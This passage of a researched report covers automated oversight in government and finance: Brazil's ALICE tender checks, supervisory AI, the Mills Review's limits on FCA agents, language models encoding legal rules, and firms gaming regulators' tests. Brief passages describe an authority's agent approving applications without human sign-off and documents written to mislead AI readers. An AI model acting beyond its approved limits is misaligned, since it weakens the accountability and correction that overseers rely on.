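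When a check finds a match, the paying agency still decides whether to pay. In benefit programs it must verify the match, notify the person and usually allow 30 days for a challenge. In September 2025 the Treasury waived the formal agreements that agencies had needed for much of this matching. The waiver also removed the cost-benefit analysis that came with each agreement, which was one way to find out which checks are worth running.

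Central banks also screen payments between private parties. The governor of Kazakhstan's central bank says AI has made the country's anti-fraud centre 80 times faster at analysing suspicious transactions, according to Xinhua's *AI speeds up suspicious transactions screening 80-fold in Kazakhstan* (2026). He gave no figures for money saved or payments wrongly held, so it is unclear whether the centre stops more fraud or only produces alerts faster.

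### ALICE and Brazil's public tenders

Brazil continuously checks government purchases before officials sign the contracts. The CGU, the federal government's internal audit office, developed the system, called ALICE after the Portuguese for "analyser of tenders, contracts and notices". The separate federal audit court also uses it. In *ALICE*, Borges, Belga and colleagues write as CGU auditors about their own tool. The office has about 1,157 audit staff, and public purchasing in Brazil totals about R$633bn a year.

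Each morning ALICE collects new tenders from government purchasing sites, about 500 a day, and runs them through 37 automated tests. Some search the text for clauses that shut out competitors, such as a specification so detailed that only one supplier can meet it. Others look up suppliers in government databases to find companies banned from public contracts. A price test compares each item with past government purchases, allowing for quantity and location. In one case it flagged half-litre bottles of water priced at R$147.65 each.

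ALICE emails its findings to more than 900 people in 312 public bodies. At the end of 2024, 45% of users worked at the CGU and 26% at bodies it audits. Sending alerts to the audited bodies lets honest officials correct a tender before bidding closes, but it also shows dishonest officials which wording to avoid. The most serious alerts automatically open a task for CGU auditors, who decide whether the suspicion is justified.

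The number of tests makes false alarms a serious problem. If each of the 37 tests wrongly flagged just 1% of lawful tenders, and the errors were independent, about 31% of lawful tenders would trigger at least one alert. With 500 tenders a day, auditors would have about 155 false alerts to read. Borges and colleagues report that the CGU switches off the worst-performing tests, and that users came to trust the system more as false positives fell. The CGU had suspended ALICE in 2016 because of technical and organisational problems, and it needed both better software and faster audit procedures to make the alerts useful.

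An audit that starts from an alert can now take as little as 8 days, against an average of 400 for a conventional one. The two jobs probably differ, since checking one tender is narrower than auditing a whole program, but 8 days is short enough to stop a contract before anyone signs it. Menezes (2022) studied the audit court's use of ALICE from 2017 to 2020 and found that it had protected about R$291m from potentially improper spending. That figure is a better measure than the R$11.7bn of tenders that received alerts between 2019 and 2023, because an alert may be wrong or lead to nothing.

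### Small traders and fraud out of reach

Continuous checks cost small firms more in proportion to their size. Italy at first exempted businesses with sales of up to €65,000 from electronic invoicing, but has required it of all businesses since January 2024, according to Grant Thornton's *Italy the European pioneer of electronic invoicing*. In *VAT in the Digital Age* (2025), Accountancy Europe expects the EU rules to be a challenge for many tax authorities and businesses, especially smaller companies.

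False alarms can hurt small firms more than the paperwork does. Suppose a small exporter buys goods for €100,000 plus €20,000 in VAT and sells them abroad for €105,000. It will make €5,000 once the VAT is refunded, but until then it is €15,000 out of pocket. If software holds the refund for three months because the exporter's supplier looks suspicious, the exporter may run out of cash before it can show it did nothing wrong. Honest start-ups also share some features with missing traders, such as a recent registration and fast growth, so cautious buyers may avoid them.

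Dishonest firms can adjust the figures that the authority can't yet check. When Ethiopia introduced electronic reporting of sales, firms reported higher sales but also higher costs, which cancelled part of the gain in tax. An invoice exchange like Italy's doesn't record cash sales made without an invoice. In Brazil, ALICE covers state and city tenders only if they appear on one of the sites it collects from, and the CGU is still connecting it to the national purchasing portal. A check for dead payees won't catch someone who claims benefits in the name of a living person.

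## Supervising banks and markets with AI

Financial supervisors have a harder job than tax authorities, which can often check an invoice or a payment against a second record of the same event. Supervisors judge whether a bank could survive heavy losses or whether an insurer treats its customers fairly, and no database holds the answer. They work in a cycle, which *High expectation but low integration* (Chiu and Prenio, 2026) divides into planning, risk assessment, engagement with the firm, action and reporting.

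Supervision of a mid-sized bank might go like this. Every quarter the bank reports its loans, losses and capital, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A supervisor compares the report with earlier ones and with those of similar banks, then asks about anything odd. Inspectors occasionally visit to read loan files and interview managers. The bank agrees to fix any faults they find by a certain date, and the supervisor checks that it did. If the bank repeatedly fails to fix them, it may face a fine or limits on its business.

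Supervisors see little of what a bank does between its regulatory returns, and those returns depend on the bank's own judgement. If a builder stops repaying a loan, the bank can lend it enough to cover the interest and keep reporting the original loan as sound.

### What suptech changes at each step

Supervisory technology, or suptech, is software that authorities use to supervise firms. The Monetary Authority of Singapore coined the word in 2017. Suptech's most established use is collecting and checking data. Software can reject a return with inconsistent figures, and it can compare banks to find possible errors that a supervisor would miss by reading only one bank's returns. For example, if two banks lend to the same builder, and one rates the builder safe while the other expects a loss, one of them is probably wrong.

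Uniform data also lets an authority rank firms. South Africa's conduct regulator is starting its new reporting system with a return that feeds an automated risk model, according to the Cambridge SupTech Lab, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. The model will score every supervised firm on the same scale.

Language models extend this work to documents. Brazil's central bank is testing generative AI to go through banks' answers to questionnaires. Hong Kong's monetary authority is developing a tool that helps supervisors reconcile documents when they rate a bank's capital, assets, management, earnings and liquidity. Such tools save reading time, but it is hard to spot what they leave out, such as a director's objection missing from a summary of board minutes.

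In market surveillance, authorities search order and trade records for insider dealing and manipulation. A trader may place misleading orders on one exchange to move the price and profit on another, so neither exchange sees the whole scheme. The FCA handles about a billion rows of data a day. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, its chief executive, Rathi (2026), said the FCA was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets. An agent in that role might take an alert, collect the trader's other orders and the day's company news, and either pass the file to a supervisor or close it.

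Rathi gave no results. The volume of data suggests that false alerts would be the difficulty, because software that wrongly flagged one row in a million would produce 1,000 of them a day. An agent that closed most of them correctly would save a great deal of work. But supervisors would still need to reopen a random sample of the closed alerts, for the same reason that tax authorities need random audits.

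Misra, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) describe Apollo, a surveillance tool that learns from expert investigators and directs regulators to the riskiest cases. This applies the experts' skill to more cases, but a tool that imitates them will probably miss kinds of abuse they have never recognised.

### How far the Mills Review would let AI go

The agentic supervisory model that Mills proposed to the FCA in July 2026 is the fullest plan for combining these pieces. Mills describes AI's growing autonomy through five roles, each named after what the person does.

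| The person's role | What the AI does | Example in supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps with a task on demand | Searches a firm's documents |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Drafts a letter and checks the figures in it |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for guidance | Links evidence across firms and proposes further questions |
| Approver | Prepares or starts actions, and the person authorises key steps | Prepares an information request for sign-off |
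| Observer | Acts continuously within limits set in advance, and the person monitors the results | None, because Mills excludes this role for the FCA |

Mills wants the FCA to develop its AI as far as the approver stage, where a person still makes each decision. Beyond that stage, it is harder to establish who is accountable, audit what happened and correct mistakes. Mills also says the FCA must meet the standards it sets for firms, including explainability and human oversight. Supervisors would therefore remain responsible for judgements and for decisions to intervene.

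The FCA would build the model in phases. It would begin with tools for processing licence applications, supervising firms and bringing enforcement cases, and would automate routine, low-risk steps. It would then add agents that carry work through several stages, sorting firms' submissions, testing the evidence against the FCA's expectations, drafting information requests and logging open issues. A further phase would add monitoring across the whole market. The FCA would also have to coordinate its supervision, policy, intelligence and enforcement teams more closely, replace some periodic returns with data that arrives as events happen, and train its staff.

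The agents would eventually deal directly with firms' agents. For example, the FCA's agent might find that a lender's submission lacks figures on refused applicants, request them from the lender's agent, check the reply and prepare a finding for a supervisor. Both sides would need a way to prove which organisation an agent acts for and what it may disclose, a record of the exchange, and a rule for when to call in a person. Mills leaves open whether this requires machine-readable data throughout or could proceed case by case. Large firms would probably start first, while small ones might need simpler interfaces or more time.

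This exchange falls outside the human role, because Mills reserves engagement with firms for supervisors only "outside agent-to-agent communication". An information request can create weeks of work for a firm, so it matters whether an agent may send one without approval.

The approver stage is also a weaker safeguard than it appears. If an agent prepares 300 actions a day and a supervisor has six hours to review them, each action gets 72 seconds. Mills acknowledges that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to do or trust the model too readily. In the UK, named senior managers answer personally for their firm's conduct, and Mills expects that regime to come under pressure once people only approve or observe what AI does. The FCA would be using AI in a way that Mills expects to make accountability harder to trace in firms.

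The limit that Mills recommends may not hold. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, expect AI to spread through cautious authorities "by stealth" and take over increasingly senior functions, because it costs less and performs better on specific tasks. Chiu and Prenio found one authority that already uses an AI agent to handle regulatory applications. The agent checks an application's contents and looks up the applicant's data, then returns the application, sends it to a supervisor or approves it. If it approves an application without a person's sign-off, it exceeds Mills's limit.

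The FCA's board and executive will decide whether to adopt the proposals. They have few international rules to follow. IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, published an AI toolkit for supervisors in 2026, but Mills notes that such bodies are not yet trying to set comprehensive standards.

### Harms that no single firm can see

Mills argues for monitoring the whole market because firms depend on the same few AI models, data sources and cloud providers. When a supplier changes a model, each firm may notice only a slight effect.

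Suppose 30 lenders use the same model to assess applicants, and each normally receives about 100 complaints a month about refusals. Chance usually moves that number by around 10. If an update makes the model wrongly refuse more people and complaints rise by 8%, each lender sees about 108, which looks like an ordinary month. Across all 30, complaints rise from 3,000 to 3,240, whereas chance would usually move the total by only about 55. A regulator that adds up the figures can see the change within a month.

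The regulator can't yet tell why refusals rose, because higher interest rates could also increase them everywhere, so it should compare these lenders with others that use a different model. To do that, it needs to know which model each firm uses, and Mills warns that regulators may lack this information.

The FCA would apply the same approach to prices and to evidence of how firms treat their customers, and would look for misleading advertisements and new kinds of fraud. Mills also cautions that firms may avoid reasonable risks if the FCA reacts to every small deviation, so the regulator would have to reconsider how large a problem must be before it acts.

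### Crises at machine speed

Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, think that authorities need more than better monitoring. In a financial crisis, banks and funds sell assets to raise cash, the sales push prices down, and the lower prices force others to sell. AI systems that watch the same prices and react at once could shorten this process from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Officials who need a day to gather figures and convene a committee would act too late.

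The Systemic Risk Centre's *How the financial authorities can respond to AI threats to financial stability* proposes four responses. Authorities would build their own AI engines and link them directly to those of private firms. A central bank might then ask each bank's system what it would sell if government bonds fell by 5%, and add up the answers to see whether the sales would cause a further fall. Central banks would also set up automatic standing facilities, so they could lend on terms fixed in advance without first holding a meeting. Partnerships with private firms would help make up for the authorities' shortage of expertise, computing power and data.

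Danielsson and Uthemann's own work supplies a strong objection to relying on the authorities' engines. Crises are rare and each is different, so a model has few examples to learn from. The data that would reveal a growing weakness also tends to become available too late (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025). Before the 2008 crisis, authorities had not collected the necessary data, and the law prevented them from combining much of what existed. Missing data is also a problem for Mills's market-wide monitoring, which can search only the information the FCA has thought to request.

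Errors do more harm when intervention is automatic. Suppose a serious crisis begins on one trading day in 2,500, or about once in ten years. A trigger that catches 90% of crises and goes off wrongly on 0.5% of calm days would probably catch the one crisis in those ten years, but it would also produce about 12 false alarms.

Whether false alarms are acceptable depends on what the trigger does. If it offers loans against good security at an interest rate above the market's usual one, healthy banks will ignore the offer on a calm day, so a false alarm does little harm. If it halts trading or orders banks to stop selling, it could start the panic it is meant to prevent. Even the loans have a drawback, because banks that can count on them may keep less cash of their own.

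Direct links between authorities and the firms they supervise also create a risk of cyberattack. Chiu and Prenio report that authorities already worry that an intruder could move from the connecting systems into the rest of their software. A link that also carried instructions to banks would be a more valuable target.

An automatic facility would put officials in the observer role that Mills excludes for the FCA. People would still make the main decision, but in advance, by choosing the threshold, the terms and the maximum amount. That seems defensible for lending, where officials can test the terms beforehand and limit the loss. It is much harder to justify for orders to individual firms, because a model would have to assess a situation its designers had not foreseen.

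### Tools in daily use and tools on trial

Suptech as a whole is now common. The Cambridge SupTech Lab's 2024 report counted 171 authorities in 107 countries with working tools, up from 54 authorities in 2022. Only 139 authorities answered the 2024 survey, so the count must include earlier answers, and some of the rise may come from reaching more authorities. In the Lab's 2025 report, 85% of authorities in advanced economies said they used suptech, according to Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026), up from the 75% that Misra and colleagues cite for 2024. The World Economic Forum (2025) says emerging economies are closing the gap, beginning with tools for licensing and financial inclusion.

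Figures for AI adoption vary widely because the surveys asked different things. *Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025) uses the Lab's 2024 data on 112 authorities, 76 of which answered its questions on AI. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) covers 35 institutions. S&P Global cites the Lab's 2025 report on generative AI, and National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds* describes a separate Cambridge survey of 130 regulators.

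| Source | What it counted | Share of authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Gambacorta and colleagues | AI tools in full operation | 6.6% |
| Gambacorta and colleagues | Any AI work, including research and pilots | 41% |
| Central Banking | Any use of AI in supervision | about 74% |
| S&P Global | Widespread use of generative AI | 2% |
| National Technology News | AI that is transforming the regulator's operations | 2% |

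Central Banking's figure was 24.2% a year earlier, so use has grown quickly, although the survey covers so few institutions that a change in who answered could explain part of the jump. The most common use is summarising, and an authority where a few people summarise reports with AI could count as a user while being far from relying on it. S&P Global puts widespread use of generative AI among financial institutions at 30%, so supervisors are well behind the firms they oversee.

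Across 104 possible uses, Gambacorta and colleagues found that the average authority had 4.7 ideas under test, 2.8 working prototypes and 6.9 tools in operation, but many had none, and one had 45 tools in operation. Tools for checking banks' financial soundness were the most likely to have reached daily use. Those for consumer protection, which would include much of the complaint analysis that Mills wants, were mostly still tests or prototypes.

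The systems that supervisors are known to use every week mainly organise work. In Hong Kong, over 90% of the intended users work several times a week in a platform that keeps each bank's documents, correspondence and open tasks in one place. The European Central Bank's equivalent supports more than 70% of its supervisory processes. Generative AI was added to such platforms later. The European Central Bank launched a first version of a single entry point with AI assistants in February 2026.

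Connecting these systems seems to help authorities adopt AI. Of the 43 authorities that Chiu and Prenio surveyed in 2026, eight had fully connected their systems for data collection, analysis and case handling, and 15 had connected some of them. Almost half of the authorities with connected systems used generative AI, compared with 20% of the rest. About two-thirds of those without connected systems said their separate tools were good enough, and none cited a lack of money as the reason.

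Gambacorta and colleagues found that authorities with a dedicated suptech unit had 6.5 more tools in operation than similar authorities without one. Those with formal strategies for all three of suptech, data and digital change had about 20 more, but those with only one of these strategies had fewer. These are correlations, and authorities that already have many tools have more reason to set up a unit and write strategies.

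### Evidence that banks change their behaviour

None of these figures shows that supervision improved. The best evidence comes from *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025), a study of an early-warning system at Brazil's central bank. The system flags concerns about individual lenders, and supervisors follow up on them even if the lender has broken no rule. The economists compared lenders before and after a follow-up with lenders that had none.

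After an event, lenders reported about 20% more bad loans and set aside about 20% more for expected losses. They also downgraded their riskiest borrowers, which brought their ratings closer to other banks' ratings of the same borrowers. This suggests they had been understating their risks. Their capital did not change, and their profits fell only slightly.

Degryse and colleagues attribute the change to what lenders learned about their supervisor. The authority did not publish the events or require more capital, so neither investor reactions nor new capital rules can explain the response. The response was stronger when experienced supervisors handled the case, and among banks far from the supervisor's offices, which may have thought they were harder to watch. Other banks in the same municipality also began to report more accurately. If some of those banks were in the comparison group, the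 20% figure understates the effect.

The system did not choose lenders at random, so the ones it chose may have differed from the others in ways the data does not capture. However, the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and the results held when the economists matched similar lenders. A bigger limitation is that they compared scrutiny with no scrutiny. Experienced supervisors might have picked the same banks without the software, so the 20% is the combined effect of the alert and the people who acted on it.

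Lenders also became more cautious, although very few of the events concerned their loans. Compared with sounder borrowers, firms already behind on their payments received 5% less credit, at interest rates about 10% higher and for terms about 15% shorter. These firms couldn't fully replace the lost credit elsewhere, and their revenue and employment fell by about 1%.

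## Machine-readable rules and the contest between firms' and supervisors' software

In the Brazilian study, lenders corrected their reports after a supervisor asked questions. Regulators could ask far more cheaply if software did the checking, but software needs a precise rule. A machine-readable rule is a legal rule also written in a form that software can apply. A firm can use it to test a report before sending it, and the supervisor can run the same test when the report arrives. The drawback is that the firm then knows exactly what the supervisor's software checks.

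### Turning one rule into code

The Dutch government runs a website where people can check whether a building project or other activity needs a permit. Legal experts wrote the decision models behind it by hand from the country's Environment and Planning Act. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) describes a model that determines whether someone planning a wind turbine must notify the authorities before building it.

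The first step is to turn the text into conditions and exceptions. The duty applies if the turbine generates electricity and its rotor is more than 2 metres across, unless it belongs to a wind farm of three or more turbines or stands in the North Sea. In code:

notify = electricity AND rotor > 2 m AND NOT farm of three or more AND NOT North Sea

The encoder then defines each term. Suppose a farmer has two turbines and plans a third, or a neighbour's turbines stand just across the fence. An official reading the farmer's letter could ask what the exception is for and decide accordingly. The website accepts only a yes or a no, so either the programmer settles the question in advance for everyone, or the farmer guesses. Finally, the encoder writes test cases, especially near the boundaries.

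| Planned turbine | Expected result | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single turbine on land, 3 m rotor, generates electricity | Notify | The ordinary case |
| The same, with a rotor of exactly 2 m | No duty | "More than" against "at least" |
| The same, but it only pumps water | No duty | The first condition |
| A third turbine beside two existing ones | Depends on the definition | The wind farm exception |
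| Rotor size left blank | No result yet | Missing answers |

Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, and only one leads to a duty to notify. A program that always answered "no duty" would be right for the other 15 but would never detect the duty, so the tests have to give extra weight to the combination that triggers it.

This rule is easy to encode because it depends on a number and some plain facts, unlike a duty to treat customers fairly. A programmer who replaces "fairly" with "fewer than 2% of customers complain" has written a new rule. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites the argument that encoding a rule is itself an act of interpretation, and that open-ended standards are hard to encode. The paper studies Korean rules on which firms count as small, where even precise rules present a difficulty. When the law changes, transitional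 provisions can keep the old version in force for some firms, so the code has to hold both versions and determine which one applies.

### Tagged reports and shared reporting code

Reporting needs less judgement than most legal duties, and regulators have automated it furthest. In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring listed companies to tag their accounts using a standard called XBRL. Each figure carries labels from a shared dictionary. The number 5,000,000 might be labelled as revenue, in US dollars, for the year to 31 December 2025. Software can then collect revenue figures from thousands of companies, or check that a company's assets equal its liabilities plus its owners' equity.

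A tag identifies what a figure represents but does not show that the figure is accurate. Companies choose the tags and can create their own if the dictionary has nothing suitable. These custom tags make their accounts harder to compare with those of other companies.

The derivatives industry has gone further and encoded the reporting rules themselves. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, and banks must report their trades to databases called trade repositories. Each bank used to interpret the rules for itself, so the two parties to a trade could report it differently. The industry's trade association, ISDA, now has a committee of firms that agrees on one interpretation and publishes it as free code. ISDA's *DRR InfoHub* (2023), which is still being updated, lists 14 sets of reporting rules in nine jurisdictions that ISDA has committed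 to cover.

ISDA (2025) interviewed adopters of its code with the consultancy Capgemini. Four firms were using the code and 15 were trying it out. One bank said that repositories accepted 98.2% of its reports under new EU rules, and another reported 100% in Singapore. WatersTechnology's *Regis-TR and the Emir Refit blame game* reports that nearly 25% were rejected across the EU when the same rules began. The comparison probably overstates the code's benefit, because its first users included banks as large as JP Morgan and some of the early problems were the repositories' fault. ISDA also reports savings of up to 50%, but it is promoting its own product. More convincingly, one firm reused 92% of its existing code when Canada's new rules arrived. The French bank Natixis CIB adopted the code in April 2026, according to Mondo Visione's *Natixis CIB Adopts ISDA's Digital Regulatory Reporting Solution*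 (2026).

An accepted report can still be wrong, and shared code makes some errors harder to find. If two banks misread a rule in different ways, their reports of the same trade conflict, which alerts the supervisor, but if both use the same faulty code, the reports match. Firms that adopt ISDA's code therefore still have their own legal and compliance staff review the shared interpretation. This reduces the saving but is the main protection against a mistake that everyone copies.

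### Which version is the law

Regulators have started helping to write the code. ISDA and the Ontario Securities Commission are jointly coding updates to Canada's technical manual. South Africa's licensed repository, Strate, plans to publish the reporting rules as code before reporting begins, which ISDA says nobody has done before.

The OECD defines rules as code as "an official version of rules" that computers can use, according to Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*. That version may disagree with the text of the law. If the code prevails, a programmer who fixes a bug changes the law without a vote or consultation. If the text prevails, a firm may have broken the law by running the government's own software. Letting the text prevail is easier to defend, provided that the regulator doesn't punish firms that relied on the code in good faith.

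People affected by official code also need to be able to read it. Digital Government Hub reported in 2025 that no US government agency publishes the code that decides who is eligible for benefits. Publishing the code helps outsiders catch mistakes. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* describes how researchers encoded French family benefits in Catala, a programming language designed for law. Their results matched the official simulator, and they found a rule missing from OpenFisca, an open-source version of the same system.

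### How well language models write legal code

Encoding rules by hand is expensive. The IRS spent $16m and more than two years on Direct File, its free tax-filing system. Language models could cut that cost. Their measured accuracy has risen quickly, but it depends heavily on the kind of text.

Digital Government Hub ran its experiments in 2024 and early 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model got none of the income and asset limits in US states' benefit rules right without the policy documents, but did much better with them. Graus gave a newer model, GPT-5.1, the text of Dutch environmental law, along with the questions each program should ask and the results it could return. GPT-5.1's programs agreed with the official ones in 51% to 53% of 13,080 test scenarios, averaged across 58 decision models. One program, which checks whether a notice about a wind turbine's noise is complete, closely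 resembled the official version in structure but gave the same result only 30% of the time. Graus ran each task five times, and in 19 of the 58 tasks the best attempt matched the official model on every scenario. However, an agency with no official model to compare against wouldn't know which attempt to keep.

US tax forms suit the method better. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models write one small function for each box on a form. They ran the program on sample returns, compared every box with the correct figure and had the model rewrite whatever was wrong. They then tested the finished program on accountants' returns that had not been used to build it. The table shows the share of 2025 returns on which each model's program got every figure right, using the better of two repair methods for that model.

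| Model | First attempt | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 77.5%* |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 95% |

*75% under the strictest marking.

Writing a program was also much more reliable than having the model fill in the return itself. Even with web search, GPT-6 filled in only 66% of returns correctly.

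Still, a perfect score covers only the code that the tests run, and the test returns reached about 73% of its branches, the alternative paths that different taxpayers would take. To check further, Han and colleagues picked 50 boxes at random and had an AI tool try to prove that Claude Opus 5.5's version always gave the same result as the reference code. The tool succeeded for 43. Of the other seven, the model was wrong in six and the reference code was wrong in one, where it gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 amount instead of $200,000.

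One mistake can also cause errors in thousands of cases. GPT-5.5 encoded the refund line on the 2024 form incorrectly, so every return with a refund came out wrong. More than 90% of the boxes were correct, but only 35% of returns were correct.

Officials had already done much of the interpretation when they drafted the tax forms and instructions. To test models without that help, Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, asked nine models to encode ten provisions of EU law, then used a logic solver to find every situation in which two versions gave different results. About half of the 304 pairs they could usefully compare gave different results in at least one case. Four models' versions of the EU's AI Act banned a system that sorts people by race for the police, and four did not. They differed because some applied an exception for law enforcement to all police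 use, while others applied it only to data that the police had acquired lawfully. Commentators also disagree over this clause.

A legislature could use this method before a law takes effect, to find sentences that need redrafting. The method can't find mistakes that all the models share. The check in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) has the same weakness. It translates Texas statutes into logic, back into English and into logic again, and compares the two logical versions. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version may lack it too, and the check then passes despite the error.

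### Automated compliance and the cost of regulating

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that AI will make many rules cheaper to obey. AI agents could follow changes in the law, translate them into company procedures, run required tests and file reports. Some rules whose costs now outweigh their benefits would then become worthwhile.

Suppose a safety rule prevents £80,000 of harm per firm each year but costs each firm £100,000, of which £30,000 is paperwork and £70,000 is better equipment. If AI cuts the paperwork cost by 90%, the total falls to £73,000 and the rule becomes worth having. The saving is modest because AI doesn't make the equipment cheaper. The cost of a rule that only requires reports would fall by the full 90%. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, expects compliance costs to fall close to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier think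 more of them will remain. For example, AI can't shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a product's release.

One proposal is for some laws to take effect only once a tool can automate compliance. An example is a law restricting the export of AI models that would help a novice engineer a pathogen. It would take effect when the government found a tool that identifies such models with error rates of at most 1%, for no more than $10,000 per model (both figures are illustrative). If only one model in 100 falls under the law, even 1% error rates would make about half of the tool's flags wrong.

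The trigger protects firms from a costly rule that takes effect too early, and small firms gain most from the cap on costs. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that the danger might arrive before the tool is ready. They expect the prospect of a market to encourage developers to build the tool, although the firms facing regulation would be better off if nobody built it.

They also suggest lighter treatment for firms that properly use an approved compliance tool, such as fewer inspections or a presumption that they obeyed the rules. Firms that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information would lose this protection. That condition matters because automation would let firms submit inaccurate or outdated data faster. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* points out that firms already commonly submit such data and that agencies often lack the resources to pursue them.

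### When passing the test is cheaper than improving

Even a firm that reports truthfully may adjust its behaviour to a test it knows. Computer scientists call the problem strategic classification. Suppose a firm has a score of x and needs t to pass. Passing is worth g to the firm, and each extra point costs c. The firm raises its score if

c × (t − x) < g

In other words, every firm between t − g/c and t moves up to the threshold.

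A regulator might score lenders from 0 to 100 on how they treat customers, and excuse those with 60 or more from an inspection that would cost them £100,000. Each extra point might cost a lender £20,000 through real improvements, such as better checks before refusing a loan, but only £5,000 through cosmetic changes that help nobody, such as getting satisfied customers to fill in more surveys.

| Lender's score | Cost of real improvement | Cost of cosmetic change | What the lender does |
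|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | £60,000 | £15,000 | Cosmetic change |
| 50 | £200,000 | £50,000 | Cosmetic change |
| 35 | £500,000 | £125,000 | Nothing |

Every lender scoring above 40 now passes, although those below 60 treat customers no better than before. Without the cosmetic option, the lender at 57 would have made real improvements, because they would have cost £60,000 and passing saves it £100,000.

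The regulator could raise the threshold to 80. Lenders would pay for at most 20 points of cosmetic improvement, so none that deserves a score below 60 would reach the new threshold. But a good lender with a score of 70 would have to spend £50,000 on surveys to pass a test it should have passed anyway.

### Companies that write for machine readers

The best evidence that firms adapt to software comes from their reports to investors. Automated downloads of US companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much of a company's audience was software from these downloads and the share of the company owned by investors equipped with AI. Companies with more machine readers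 made their filings easier for software to process.

That alone could be a courtesy to readers, so Cao and colleagues looked for a moment when companies could learn which words software might count as negative. In 2011 two finance researchers, Loughran and McDonald, published a list of words that count as negative in financial writing, such as "loss" and "impairment". Investors' software could use the list to measure the tone of a report. After publication, companies whose reports software often downloaded cut their use of the listed words by more than companies with few machine readers did. This comparison rules out explanations that affect all companies equally, such as a better economy, but not a change that happened to affect the heavily downloaded companies in the same period. A second test, using the 2018 release of the language model BERT, also pointed to machine readers as the cause.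 The effect was stronger for companies with more to gain, as the inequality above predicts.

In a working-paper version, Cao and colleagues also found that audio software rated managers' speech as more positive and excited at companies with many machine readers. The machines belonged to investors, and the study doesn't show that firms adjust their speech for regulators' software, but a bank that wants to avoid an inspection has a similar motive.

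*More Than Human* used language models to detect AI-written passages in companies' earnings calls from 2015 to 2024. Those passages were more positive in tone, but they didn't appear to help managers mislead investors, and managers with stronger reasons to mislead relied on AI text less. However, people can write documents to mislead an AI reader, so a supervisor can't assume that its software's summary of a filing is neutral.

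### Making tests harder to game

The simplest defence is to keep the test secret, as the IRS does with its audit scores. But firms can learn a secret test by watching who gets inspected, and anyone who fails one will struggle to challenge it. A regulator can limit the harm by publishing the legal rule, so that firms know how to comply, while keeping secret the statistical signals it uses to choose whom to inspect.

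Changing the test regularly also helps, because a firm that has spent money to look good on one measure must spend again to look good on the next. But companies adapted to a word list in 2011 and to a language model after 2018, so a new test delays gaming more than it prevents it. Frequent changes to the rule itself would burden honest firms, which is another reason to change only the signals.

Random inspections discourage cosmetic changes by making them more expensive. Suppose the regulator in the example inspects some of the lenders that pass, has a 4% chance of exposing a cosmetic score, and fines each lender it exposes £2m. That adds an expected £80,000 to the cost of every cosmetic change. For the lender at 57, a cosmetic change now has an expected cost of £95,000, while real improvement costs £60,000, so it improves. For the lender at 50, a cosmetic change has an expected cost of £130,000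 and would save only £100,000, so it does nothing and accepts the inspection. Even 4% may be optimistic, because inspectors find it harder to recognise a cosmetic change than to catch an invented number.

Raw data is also harder to adjust than a summary. A lender can present its complaints favourably in a ten-page report. If it has to supply every complaint and loan decision, it would need to alter thousands of records to give a false picture, and customers hold copies of many of them. The supervisor can also test old records in ways nobody had thought of when the lender filed them. But it must protect the personal data it receives, and it needs software to read so much material.

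Penalties for false reporting strengthen all of these defences, but they apply only to falsehoods. A company that replaces "loss" with a gentler but accurate word hasn't lied, and neither has a lender that surveys only its happiest customers. If a firm can lawfully raise its score without treating anyone better, the regulator has to change what it measures.

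## Screening tenders for bid rigging

Public buyers ask suppliers to compete for contracts so that none can charge too much. Bid rigging is a secret agreement among suppliers about who will win. The cartel still submits several professional-looking offers so that the bidding appears competitive. Bid rigging is illegal, and in the UK it can lead to fines of up to 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover and prison for individuals.

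*Rigged bids, real costs* (2026), a policy paper from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes how cartels rig bids. In cover bidding, firms other than the agreed winner submit bids designed to lose. One demolition contractor sent a rival its prices and told it to "go some 8% to 10% above this". Some winners agreed to compensate the losers, in one instance with more than £500,000. In market sharing, firms divide up customers or regions. Makers of water tanks, for example, marked each customer A, B or C to show which supplier would get the work. Cartel members can also take turns winning (rotation) or agree not to bid (bid suppression).

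### Why rigged bids leave traces

Honest bidders base their prices on their own costs and spare capacity, so their prices differ, whereas a cover bidder starts from the winner's price and has to bid above it while still looking plausible. Members of some Swiss cartels showed each other draft bids at regular meetings and used the average to set the winning and losing prices, according to *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (Imhof, Viklund and Huber, 2025).

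Rotation shows up in the order of the winners. Suppose three equally strong firms compete for nine contracts. If chance decided each contract, they would win in a perfectly repeating order about once in 3,280 times. However, honest firms can also take turns, because a firm that has just won a large job may bid high for the next one while its staff are busy.

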